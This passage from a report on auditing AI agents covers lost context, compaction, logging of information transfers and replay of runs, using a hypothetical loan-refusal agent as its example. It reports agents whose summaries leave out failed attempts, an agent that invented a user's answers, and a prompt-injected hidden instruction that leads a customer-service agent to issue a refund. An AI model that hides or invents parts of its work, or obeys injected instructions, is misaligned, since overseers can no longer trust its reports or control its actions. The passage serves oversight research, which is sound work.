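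The fault also made Lita forget observations about users. Each store had a limited size and, with no strengthened entries to protect, discarded the oldest first. Lita lost 73.6% of its observations about users. For the person who wrote the most messages, only 12 of 61 remained at the end.

The users had no way to see this. They rated Lita's memory of past conversations above the midpoint, which was reasonable because all 253 stored facts had survived. They rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint, although the store behind it had never worked as designed. Only one of the nine users agreed that Lita felt itself changing through its conversations. The audit showed that the mechanism meant to produce lasting change had never run, but it did not determine whether Lita had changed in some other way.

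The memory log showed that no entry had ever grown stronger, and the cause was in the source code. An auditor who only confirmed that Lita was saving entries would have missed the fault. Likewise, if a loan agent reported that it had compared an applicant with similar past cases, an auditor would have to check both that the agent had called the tool and that the comparison worked.

The study is small, and the users were the researchers' colleagues. They answered anonymously, so the researchers couldn't link each user's ratings to that user's logs. The users also rated statements that Claude Opus 4.6 drafted from Lita's stored entries and a researcher revised, rather than Lita's exact words.

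Ikeda and Ishikawa then applied other similarity tests to the recorded entries about Lita to estimate what a working test would have done. An AI judge would have merged 25.5% of the entries if it looked for redundant ones, but only 0.5% if it required the same specific observation. Two people who applied the looser standard to 100 pairs agreed barely more often than chance. The records were enough to show that the mechanism had failed, but estimating how much a repair would have changed depended on a judgment that people couldn't make consistently.

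## What is lost when intermediate turns are discarded

Ikeda and Ishikawa could diagnose Lita's memory fault because they had built the system and held all its logs. An auditor of a commercial agent usually has less of the record, because the provider withholds some of the text, the surrounding software shortens more of it while the agent runs, and the operator may delete the rest later.

In the loan case, two intermediate turns matter most. In turn two, the credit tool returned reports on two people with the same name. In turn three, the agent noted the ambiguity, picked the first report, calculated a ratio of 46% and entered the refusal. The table lists six ways to lose parts of these turns and, for each, a question the auditor could no longer answer.

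| What disappears | What the auditor can still see | Question left unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning text in turn three | Two reports, then a refusal | Did the agent notice that the reports described different people? |
| Earlier reasoning, from the model's later context | The agent's answer to a follow-up question | Did the agent base that answer on its original reasoning? |
| Older turns, replaced by a summary | A line such as "credit checked, repayments 900" | Which instructions and facts did the agent have when it refused? |
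| The tool result in turn two | The request for a report and the figure of 900 | Whose report was it, and was there another? |
| The turns of a second agent that ran the credit check | The task it received and the figure it returned | How did it choose between the reports? |
| Whole runs, through sampling or scheduled deletion | The refusal letter and rationale | Did the tool return the right report as well as the wrong one? |

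Some of these losses affect only the auditor, who can't read text that the model used. Others affect the model, which makes its next decision without text that the operator may still have on file. An auditor who confuses the two can misjudge which text the model had when it made a decision.

### How providers and scaffolds drop turns

The encrypted reasoning that commercial models return is poor archival evidence. The lender can't read it, and the provider's other models may not be able to use it. For example, if a lender moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic drops the earlier reasoning without an error message. For several of Anthropic's newest models, the encrypted copy works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so an outside auditor couldn't continue the conversation from an unlinked account with its reasoning intact.

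An auditor can at least use the bill to check for hidden reasoning, because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning even when it returns none of the text. If the billed output is much longer than the visible output, the model probably did some hidden reasoning.

A model can also lose access to its own earlier reasoning. Older Claude models keep their reasoning only until they finish answering the current request, while most current ones keep it for the whole conversation by default. For models of the GPT-5.5 generation, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a conversation in which inputs and outputs carry over from step to step but reasoning does not. If a loan officer asks such an agent the next day why it refused the applicant, the agent still has the refusal and the tool results, but not its remark about the duplicate name. Asking in the original session may therefore be little better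 than asking in a new one.

Long runs lose more because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Compaction makes room by replacing older turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version that can keep the most recent turns word for word. The version in Anthropic's *Context editing* replaces the entire history once it passes 100,000 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of one). The standard instructions for this second version are to summarize decisions and their rationale, errors, and approaches that failed. An auditor would want much the same information, but the model chooses what to include.

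OpenAI encrypts the result of compaction and doesn't intend people to read it. Developers may stop sending the items that came before it. An auditor can then read the earlier turns only if the developer saved them separately, and can't read the compacted history the agent worked from afterwards. Compaction methods vary between systems. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can summarize the history, remove tool results and reasoning, trim the history to a set proportion, or use the provider's own method.

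Compaction can remove a rule the agent is supposed to follow. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark on which compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Suppose the lender had told its agent to refer cases of uncertain identity to a person, and compaction dropped that instruction before turn three. An auditor who compared the original instructions with the refusal would wrongly report that the agent had disobeyed. The control that failed was the lender's management of the agent's context.

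Tool results can disappear in a similar way. Anthropic offers a setting that replaces all but the three most recent results with placeholders once the prompt exceeds a threshold, again 100,000 tokens by default. This happens on Anthropic's servers, just before the model reads the prompt, so the operator's own copy of the history stays complete.

That complete copy can mislead an auditor. If the lender's agent processed many applicants in one long session, the stored history might show both credit reports even though the model's context held only placeholders for them when it entered the refusal. The API's response includes the number of results cleared, and the API normally clears the oldest first. A lender that stores this number and the clearing settings can work out what was in the model's context at each decision.

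Agents also delegate work to sub-agents, which have their own context and return a result. If a sub-agent had run the credit check, the main agent's transcript might contain only a request and the figure 900. The auditor would need the sub-agent's transcript to learn that there were two reports, and would need a link between the transcripts to find it.

Finally, operators may keep only a sample of runs or delete them on a schedule. A random sample of one run in ten can show how often a problem occurs, but there is a 90% chance that it omits the refusal an applicant is disputing. Scheduled deletion may also remove only some of the records of a run. To comply with Regulation B, a lender that deleted its agent's logs after six months might still keep the first credit report, which the agent used, but not the second. An auditor could then discover that the first report described someone else,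 but not that the tool had also returned the right one.

### CTXGAP: questions about a run, with and without the intermediate turns

Studies of omission in SWE-chat counted how many actions a report mentioned, which says little about whether a reader could learn what mattered. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested that more directly. Their study, called CTXGAP and published by researchers at Tencent in October, has four steps:

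1. An agent works on a real bug in an open-source Python project. It receives four instructions in turn: investigate, fix the bug, run tests and report, and assess the remaining risk. The researchers save everything after each one.
2. A language model extracts facts from the full record, such as a failed command or an unresolved risk, and writes a question and a reference answer about each.
3. The same model answers each question from only part of the record, without seeing the reference answer.
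4. The model, in a separate role, grades each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong.

Across 37 tasks and 4,799 questions, a reader given all the agent's reports scored 52.0%. A reader given the text from the developer's terminal window, where the software may cut or collapse long outputs, scored 73.6%. A reader given the full context, including reasoning text and complete tool results, scored 92.7%, which is 40.7 points higher than the reader given the reports.

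The agent itself scored 93.6% when the researchers questioned it in a copy of the session. While a session is still intact, an auditor could learn about as much by asking the agent what happened as by reading the full transcript. This result doesn't extend to questions about causes, which the earlier hint tests cover. The auditor must also know what to ask, and someone who has read only a routine report has no reason to ask about a failed command that the report doesn't mention.

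The gap remained even when the agent succeeded. Hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the bug in 30 of the 37 tasks. At the end of those runs, a reader with the reports scored 57.1% and a reader with the full context scored 91.9%, a gap of 34.8 points. The reader with the full context scored higher in 28 of the 30 tasks, even though the agent had just been explicitly told to assess the remaining risk.

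Later reports also did little to fill earlier gaps. By the end of a run, the reports had failed to convey an average of 22.3 facts, 18.9 of them from earlier stages.

### What went missing

In one case, an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, discovered that its fix could break sites with certain custom user accounts. If a user changed their password and then visited from another device, the site could return a server error instead of logging them out as before. The agent's reports never conveyed this. The reader identified the problem in all three attempts when given the full context, but in none of three when given only the reports.

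In another task, the agent backed up its changes and restored the original files to compare test results with and without the changes. The command crashed before any test ran. The agent then recovered its changes from the backups and completed the comparison, but its reports described only the successful attempt. The final result was sound, but an auditor reviewing how the agent handles files would want to know about the failed attempt.

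The reports often mentioned an event too briefly to be useful. Two people examined 195 facts that the reports had failed to convey. The first attributed 55.4% of them to events mentioned without enough detail and 42.1% to events not mentioned at all. The second attributed 59.2% and 33.7% to these causes. The margins of error are too wide to establish that insufficient detail accounts for more than half. One report, for instance, mentioned a test with a fake database program but didn't identify the two scripts the agent had written or explain what each did.

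Inserting extra brief mentions of 99 such events didn't measurably change scores. Inserting evidence from the tool calls and their results raised scores by 18.9 points compared with the brief mentions, or by 13.8 points after excluding cases where the evidence closely resembled the reference answer. If the loan agent's rationale had said only that it "resolved a duplicate credit record", an auditor would have known that something needed checking but not how the agent had chosen.

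Better writing closed only a small part of the gap. When a model with access to the full context rewrote the reports at roughly their original length, scores rose by 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on the kinds of fact that reports most often omit produced a gain of 8.5 points, which is not meaningfully different. An agent might gain less in practice, because the rewriting model had a second look at the whole run.

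### How far the CTXGAP figures apply

The method favours the full context because the questions came from it, so a score of 52.0% doesn't mean that reports omit half of what a supervisor needs. Some questions asked for exact commands or line numbers, which few supervisors would want. But such details don't explain the whole gap. The gap was 36.9 points on a small set of questions that two models both classified as not depending on literal details, and 36.1 points on questions that two models both rated useful to a supervisor. Nobody asked human supervisors which facts they would have wanted.

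Xu and colleagues also tested whether supplying missing facts would change the decisions of a model acting as supervisor. The model changed its next instruction 18.9 points more often when it was given an omitted fact than when it was given one it already had. But when the researchers checked seven of the new instructions by hand, only one explicitly addressed the added fact.

The measurement seems reliable. When two people regraded the answers to 360 questions, the gap was 40.5 points by their grades and 41.0 by the model's. A separate set of DeepSeek models wrote its own questions about the same runs and found a gap of 39.8 points.

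The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. The 37 tasks weren't a random sample of the 76 that the researchers collected, and they were easier on average. Only 10.8% were in the hardest group, compared with 25.0% of the full collection. The gap was 46.2 points on the other 39 tasks, so the headline figure may be too low for difficult work. However, those runs also took place later and used a different version of the prompts. All the tasks involved Python code. A loan decision takes fewer steps, so its rationale may cover a larger share of them, but a single omitted step can decide the outcome.

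### Reasoning summaries and raw reasoning

CTXGAP's full context included raw reasoning text, which auditors of commercial models seldom get. In the few SWE-chat sessions that contained any reasoning, the median length was 40 characters, about the length of "Two applicants match; using first report."

Empty summaries can also prevent researchers from studying a model's reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and describes their reasoning summaries as often empty and at best compressed and possibly unfaithful. The study therefore scored only the final legal assessments and reported the billed length of the hidden reasoning.

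In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared displayed summaries with the hidden reasoning behind them. The hidden text was more detailed, although they couldn't guarantee that the versions they compared matched the originals exactly.

A summary could also change the order of the reasoning. If an agent writes "refuse" and then works out the debt ratio, the calculation may be a justification for a decision it had already made. A summary that put the calculation first would remove this clue, though the clue isn't proof, since a model may state a guess and then check it properly.

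A lender that wants to keep raw reasoning can choose a model that returns it. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral do so, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026). Raw reasoning can still omit what influenced the decision, as the hint tests showed, but the lender would at least have the agent's remark about the two reports.

### Actions, reasoning or both

Whether an auditor needs the agent's actions or its reasoning more depends on the question, but actions matter far more for questions about what happened. When Xu and colleagues removed only the reasoning text from the full context, the score fell slightly, from 92.7% to 89.0%.

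The loss may be larger than this average on questions about choices. Decisions, rejected options and assumptions accounted for only about 9% of the information missing from the reports, so they had little effect on the overall score. The loan agent's choice between two reports belongs in this group.

For detecting hidden influences, the reasoning text matters more than the final answer. In Young's hint tests, the hint appeared far more often in the reasoning text than in the final answer. The models used no tools, so these tests don't compare reasoning with a full log of actions.

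Reasoning alone can badly mislead an auditor about what happened, as it did in Transluce's interview case, where the agent invented the user's answers. An auditor who can't get the full record should therefore ask for the execution log first and use the reasoning text for leads.

A lender could measure the difference for its own agent. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, describe a test that gives AI readers the reasoning only, the actions only, or all messages. It adds a cue to some prompts and scores how often each reader attributes the outcome to the cue. Adapted to loans, with a note reading "probably decline" as the cue, the score is:

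R = [P(refusal | note) − P(refusal | no note)] / P(refusal | note)

score = min(P(reader blames the note | note and refusal) / R, 1)

R is the smallest share of refusals that the note could have caused when it was present. If the agent refuses an application 20% of the time without the note and 40% of the time with it, R is 0.5. A reader who blames the note for 30% of the refusals that follow it scores 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. A reader who blames the note every time would score 1, so the lender would also have to count false alarms on applications without the note.

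### A record each time information moves

Google engineers Shah and Kathrotia propose logging the moments when information can be lost. They divide an agent's information into four stores: the text the model can currently read, the session history, long-term memory, and the outside systems the agent acts on. The scaffold writes a short record whenever information moves between stores, for example through a tool result, a compaction, an action or a delegation to a sub-agent. A hash chain links the records.

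Ordinary logs miss many of these transfers. Systems with long-term memory periodically merge old entries. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that merging can delete the exact identifier or date a later action needs, while leaving a summary that still scores well on tests of recall. They recommend recording each stored item's source, time and later changes. If the loan agent saved "monthly repayments: 900" to memory without the name of the person on the credit report, it could repeat the mistake in future applications, and the original error would be harder to find each time.

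Text can still influence a decision after the scaffold has removed it. Model servers often store intermediate calculations for text they have processed to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment with open models in which the agent abandoned a line of work and the scaffold deleted it from the conversation, but the server kept the calculations. They changed the decision under test in 25 of 63 cases. A transcript of what the scaffold sent would have looked complete but omitted a cause of the decision. Clearing the stored calculations fixed the problem in every case.

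A transfer record contains:

- the kind of transfer, its time and its place in the session;
- the component that acted, and the permission it had;
- identifiers and hashes of what went in and what came out, with labels for source and sensitivity;
- any checks that the scaffold ran, and their results;
- after a rollback, the versions of the files, conversation and server memory that it restored.

The records in the prototype averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers would take up about half a megabyte. Creating a record usually took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

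Shah and Kathrotia tested the records on 240 synthetic runs, half of which contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval.

| Record | Faults detected | False alarms | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard activity tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, with checks that need no AI model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
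| All transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

These results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers designed both the records and the faults. The runs test whether the chosen fields can expose the problems the researchers had in mind, not how often those problems occur or what else goes wrong in real use. The comparison between fields is more informative. The share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, to 65.0% without permissions and server identifiers, and to 83.3% without the record of what each summary had dropped.

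### What to keep when space is limited

CTXGAP shows roughly how much each kind of record raises the score relative to its length. The last column gives the points gained per thousand characters added to the previous row.

| What the reader has | Average length in characters | Score | Points per 1,000 added characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% | |
| All reports | 6,564 | 52.0% | 7.0 |
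| Plus notes between tool calls | 7,533 | 54.5% | 2.6 |
| Plus a header for each tool call | 13,065 | 63.9% | 1.7 |
| Plus the last ten tool outputs | 18,256 | 69.0% | 1.0 |
| Terminal text | 25,477 | 73.6% | 0.6 |
| Everything except reasoning text | 107,388 | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Everything | 167,389 | 92.7% | 0.06 |

Keeping every report instead of just the last gives by far the largest gain for the resources used. Notes and tool-call headers come next, and raw reasoning takes the most resources per point gained. These are averages over many kinds of question, though, and an auditor might badly need the one sentence of reasoning in which the loan agent noted the duplicate name.

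A structured summary also scores well for its length. Written under fixed headings by a model with access to the full context, it scored 45.2% on its own, with less than half the text of all the reports. The instructions for a summary greatly affect how much it recovers. In a separate test on 30 tasks, the researchers added different summaries to the original reports and asked about facts that a reader couldn't infer from those reports. An ordinary progress summary recovered 3.1% of these facts and a structured one 28.1%. A summary told to cover failures, facts, progress and the state of the working environment recovered 60.2%, but it was more than three times as long as the ordinary one. When the researchers limited it to about the ordinary summary's length, it recovered 11.0%.

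Because a model writes these summaries, an auditor should use them to find the relevant part of the log, not to replace it. Storage is a weak reason to discard the log. At one byte per character, the full context of a million runs like those in CTXGAP would take up about 167 gigabytes before compression. Privacy is a better reason, since a loan transcript contains the personal details of the applicant and, in this case, of a stranger with the same name. Shah and Kathrotia suggest putting sensitive text in an encrypted or access-controlled store and keeping only hashes and pointers in the main log. A pointer is useful only while the text behind it exists, so the lender has to set the deletion schedules for the log and the store together.

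For the loan agent, two transfer records would cover the essential facts of turns two and three. The record for turn two would identify both credit reports, including the one the agent didn't use. The record for turn three would link the refusal to the information it was based on. In the prototype, records averaged 421 bytes for a tool result and 711 bytes for an action, so the two together would take up about 1.1 kilobytes.

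The scaffold can show which reports the model could read, but not which one it relied on, and here it could read both. The lender could solve this by making the refusal tool require the number of the credit report the agent used. An auditor could then open that report, compare the name and date of birth with the applicant's, and redo the sum. If the agent entered the wrong report number, the repayments in that report wouldn't match the 900 in its calculation.

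## What replaying a transcript adds, and where it fails

If the refusal tool records a report number, an auditor can see which credit report the loan agent used. The number doesn't show whether the agent would have approved the applicant with the other report, or whether it would refuse again tomorrow. To find out, the auditor has to run the agent again, with one input changed (counterfactual replay) or with the same inputs (re-execution).

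### How to re-execute a run

Re-execution starts from the state in which the agent made its decision. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, defines this state as the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, also record the model version, its settings and the agent's permissions. If the surrounding software reads the clock or draws random numbers, Jarmak would save those values too, so that the software takes the same path again. The auditor then works through five steps:

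1. Restore the files and databases to their state just before the chosen turn.
2. Check the restoration. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, repeat every recorded action in a simulated online retailer and continue only if each result matches the record byte for byte.
3. Give the model the recorded history up to that turn and let it generate the next turn itself.
4. Answer its tool calls. If the model makes the same call as before, return the recorded result.
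5. Let the agent finish, repeat the whole procedure many times, and compare the outcomes.

The fourth step causes the most trouble, because the model may make a call it didn't make the first time. If the loan agent now requests the applicant's employment history, the transcript contains no result to return. The auditor then needs a working copy of the tool or a simulation of it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model.

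Connecting the agent to live tools for an audit would be a mistake, since fifty reruns could send fifty refusal letters. Simulated tools are safer. Jarmak separates work that software can safely repeat, such as searching files, from actions that change outside systems, such as opening a support ticket. Some services accept an identifier that lets them recognize a repeated request and return their first response, but others don't. Shah uses only simulated tools and doesn't cover real side effects.

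Restoring the environment can fail even under good conditions. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) re-ran the recorded commands of coding agents in isolated containers. They ignored differences in timestamps, temporary file names and memory addresses, but could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs. The remaining 24 printed other values that change each time.

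Replayed outcomes need not match the originals word for word. Mandl and colleagues propose choosing the properties that matter before the run and comparing only those. For code, their suggestions include tested behaviour, new dependencies and security findings. For the loan agent, the natural choices are the decision, the credit report used and the calculated ratio. Shah's software reports an action-match rate for each replay, presumably the share of steps at which the agent repeats its recorded action. Shah publishes no measured rates, so an auditor has no benchmark for a normal rate.

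### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the output should be the same every time.

In practice, running a model again on the same prompt often produces a different output, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

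The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

The order of additions depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. With a small batch, the software may split a long sum between several processor cores to keep them busy. With a large batch, one core may do the whole sum. One customer's output can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the server. Changing the order usually changes the result only slightly, but even a slight change can affect which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

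Thinking Machines wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test, an improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A lender that runs an open model on its own servers can accept that slowdown for an audit. Shah reports that a local model also replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. A customer of a hosted model can't control the server's load. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company no longer accepts a non-default temperature for its recent models, so an auditor can't request temperature zero from them.

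A single token that differs between runs matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because it can lead to a different tool call, and the agent then receives different information. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs at temperature zero in which a coding agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then diverged.

Stable averages can hide this variation. When *MemCode* (2026) repeated a test of a hosted model six times at temperature zero, the number of correct answers stayed between 1,199 and 1,212 out of 1,540. Similarly, a lender's agent could refuse almost the same number of applicants in each run, yet approve some applicants in one run and refuse them in the next.

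### When the provider retires the model

Re-execution requires the original model, and hosted models don't stay available for long. Requests to a model that Anthropic has retired return an error. Anthropic retired the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, after 14 months. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models, and it will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026. Fine-tuned versions become unavailable when their base models do.

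US lenders must keep consumer credit records for 25 months. If a lender used Sonnet 4.5 to refuse an applicant on the last day the model was available, it would still have the file in 2028 but couldn't rerun the decision after that day. An auditor could still reread the transcript without the model and find that the agent had used the wrong credit report.

A rerun may also go to the wrong model without returning an error. The data platform Databricks has redirected requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since November 19, 2026. An auditor who overlooked this would test a different model from the one that made the decision. Testing the replacement helps predict how the lender's agent will behave from now on, but it provides little evidence about the old refusal.

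Replay is sometimes still possible after a model is retired. OpenAI says it can sometimes provide dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has given no date. A lender that expects disputes would be safer doing its important reruns before the retirement date, or using an open model and keeping a copy.

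### Changing one thing at a time

Causal Agent Replay, the method in Shah's paper, treats a run as a chain of causes. It changes one link, has the same model continue from there many times, and compares the outcomes with the original. Shah defines five kinds of change.

| Change | Example in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Redraw the agent's action | Let the agent choose between the two credit reports again |
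| Force an action | Make it choose the second report |
| Replace a tool result | Return only the applicant's own report |
| Edit the earlier history | Put a different postcode in the application file |
| Swap the model | Let a newer model take over from turn three |

The first change adds no new content and measures how much the outcome depends on chance at that step. Shah uses it to look for the step that caused a failure. In one example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision the agent had already made, although it is the obvious step to blame.

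Redrawing each step in turn isn't enough to find the decision, because the agent also makes every later choice again. If it redoes the harmless order lookup, it also decides again whether to refund, so the lookup appears to matter too. Shah therefore takes the decision to be the last step at which a redraw still has a statistically significant effect on the outcome, after which the agent is committed.

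Shah tested this rule on an artificial three-step process in which the middle step determined the outcome, and the rule correctly identified that step. All the validation used artificial processes with known causes, so it's unclear how well the method works on real agents.

Redrawing also misses a mistake that the agent makes every time, as described earlier for reasoning steps. To test for such a mistake, the auditor has to replace the credit report instead.

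### The refused loan, rerun 150 times

Suppose the auditor has the original model and simulated tools, and restarts the agent from turn three. The history in each rerun contains only one credit report, so the agent doesn't have to choose between two. The auditor runs three versions 50 times each. The results are invented for illustration.

| Credit report | Postcode | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
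| The other person's | Original | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| The applicant's | Original | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| The applicant's | Different | 3 of 50 | 6% |

The first two rows support what the transcript suggested. With the wrong report the agent always refuses, and with the right one it usually approves, a difference of 76 percentage points. (Fifty refusals out of fifty don't prove that the agent would never approve. If it refused 94% of the time, it would still produce this result in about one test in twenty.)

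The second row also shows that the agent still refuses 12 times with the right report, even though the applicant is then well within the lender's debt limit. Something other than the debt rule must be causing those refusals, and this couldn't be learned from the transcript.

The third row suggests that the postcode is part of it. The difference between the last two rows is 24% − 6%, or 18 points. Its standard error is:

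√(0.24 × 0.76 / 50 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 50) = 0.0691

The 95% interval is 0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.0691, or about 4 to 32 percentage points. So the postcode probably affects how often the agent refuses this applicant, but the effect could be small or very large.

The earlier formula for the minimum share of refusals caused by a note also applies to the postcode. It gives (0.24 − 0.06) / 0.24, or 75%, so at least about nine of the twelve refusals depend on the postcode, though the auditor can't tell which ones.

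None of this settles what drove the original refusal. In that run the agent used the wrong report, and with that report and the original postcode it refuses every time. Changing the postcode might make no difference there, but the auditor hasn't tested it. The postcode could also have influenced which of the two reports the agent picked. These reruns can't detect that, because each contains only one report. The auditor would have to restart the agent with both reports and compare how often it picks the first one with each postcode. Even then, those frequencies might not show whether the postcode affected the choice in the original run, which was a single draw.

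The frequencies still matter to the lender because its agent will process other applications. They could also supply the kind of counterfactual explanation that the EU Court of Justice suggested. For this agent, an honest explanation would be in terms of probability, namely that refusal would have been about a quarter as likely with the right report and the other postcode.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

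In the loan case, the auditor already suspected a specific cause. But coding and customer-service runs can last dozens of turns, and an auditor may know that a run failed without knowing which turn to change. Having a model read the transcript and name the step takes little compute but is unreliable. Shah cites a benchmark of failed runs on which the best method identified the correct step only about 14% of the time.

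*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which replacing the agent's action with the ideal action turns failure into success. Replay can test whether a step meets this definition, but only if somebody knows the ideal action.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a model propose three small corrections for each step and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. It reports a working correction for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but it re-ran the task only for programming problems. In the other three sets of tasks, which supplied 354 of the 555 corrections, a model predicted whether the correction would work.

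A successful rerun can also be luck. Canale and Soulis control for this by running the agent five times with a corrected action and five times with its original action, both from the same step. The score is the difference:

causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action

The test used 62 failed runs in which an agent had to handle refunds, product recalls and similar tasks. When these runs were restarted at a random step with nothing changed, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, even a useless correction would often have seemed to work. Grok 4.7's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, the largest increase among the 13 models, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. For five of the runs, no model found a correction that worked.

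In one of these runs, the agent had paid several refunds for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven models rewrote the email in step 43, and the agent then succeeded in five of five attempts, compared with one of five when it repeated its original email. Another model changed the refund amount in step 42. The agent then failed all five times, although it succeeded in three of five with its original refund. An auditor would have had trouble predicting these results from the text of the two proposals.

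Canale and Soulis stress that a step where a correction works isn't necessarily where the failure began. If an agent skips the refund policy in step 5 and pays the wrong amount in step 40, a correction at either step can make the run succeed. Likewise, the refused applicant would get the loan whether the auditor supplied the right credit report in turn two or forced an approval in turn three, but only the first change identifies the error.

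Shen and colleagues look for the cause of a failure without making corrections. They restart a failed run repeatedly from many different points and estimate the agent's chance of success from each one. The cause should lie where that chance falls. In one run, a coding agent's estimated chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at the sixth step, when a routine file search led it to the wrong part of the program. Nothing in that step looked like a mistake. Across 47 failed runs, the largest fall usually came early, often before the agent had edited anything.

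These measurements often disagree with AI judgments based on the transcript. Four OpenAI models acted as judges and named the first mistake in each run. Shen and colleagues measured no fall in the agent's chance of success at 66% of the steps the judges named. Only 7 of 188 answers identified the step with the largest fall. A human annotator did somewhat better, but five of the ten steps tested from that person's labels also showed no fall. Many of these comparisons used as few as 16 continuations on each side, so they could easily miss a small effect.

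The measurements are also limited because many failures don't have a single cause. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps. When the researchers simulated repeats of their full procedure, they found the same step only 28% of the time. The procedure was much better at finding the point after which the run was almost certain to fail.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion with simulated airline and retail customers. They looked for the first action that made the correct final state of the database unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such an action. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the job, while the correct state was still reachable.

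This also undermines the benchmarks that developers use to test error-finding tools. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always picks the last step matches the labelled answer 67% to 96% of the time. For failures with a decisive step that replay can confirm, the rule does about as well as chance. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a benchmark whose creators had inserted the errors and found that no reasoning followed the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. An auditor considering such a tool should ask how much it improves on rules like these.

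### Cost, unrealistic edits and interacting causes

Replay takes many runs. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, including about 55 to test the judges' answers. The loan example used 150 runs and still left an interval 27 points wide. Halving that width would take about four times as many runs. The auditor would need nearly 1,700 runs for each postcode to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 24% to 20%. The experiment on religion described earlier found a bias of about that size, a 3.7-point gap in approvals. A lender would usually do better to spread the runs over many applications, which would also show whether the effect extends beyond one applicant.

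An auditor who tests many factors will also get false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 20 factors that have no effect will produce one apparent effect on average. The auditor should retest any surprising result with fresh runs before reporting it.

Editing a transcript can produce misleading results. The applicant's postcode may appear in the application, the credit report and a letter from an employer. If the auditor changes it only in the application, the agent may notice the mismatch and refuse because it suspects fraud, which would look like an effect of the postcode. Forcing an action can cause a similar contradiction, as when the agent has just chosen the first report in its reasoning and the auditor makes it use the second. It is safer to make the change before the agent starts reasoning about it, and this is the only option when the provider withholds the reasoning.

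Conversations are even harder to replay. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's past replies and then plays back the user's recorded messages. This isolates the effect of the reply, but a real user might have answered the new reply differently. For example, if a loan agent's new reply asked the applicant which of two credit reports was theirs, the transcript would contain no answer to play back.

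Finally, causes can interact, so the effect of one depends on another. Shah gives the example of a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. In the artificial test, the published total implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Both steps went wrong in the failed run. Redrawing either step while keeping the other wrong lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%, so each step seems to account for 70 percentage points. These two effects add up to 140 points, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance only to 9%, a total effect of 91 points.

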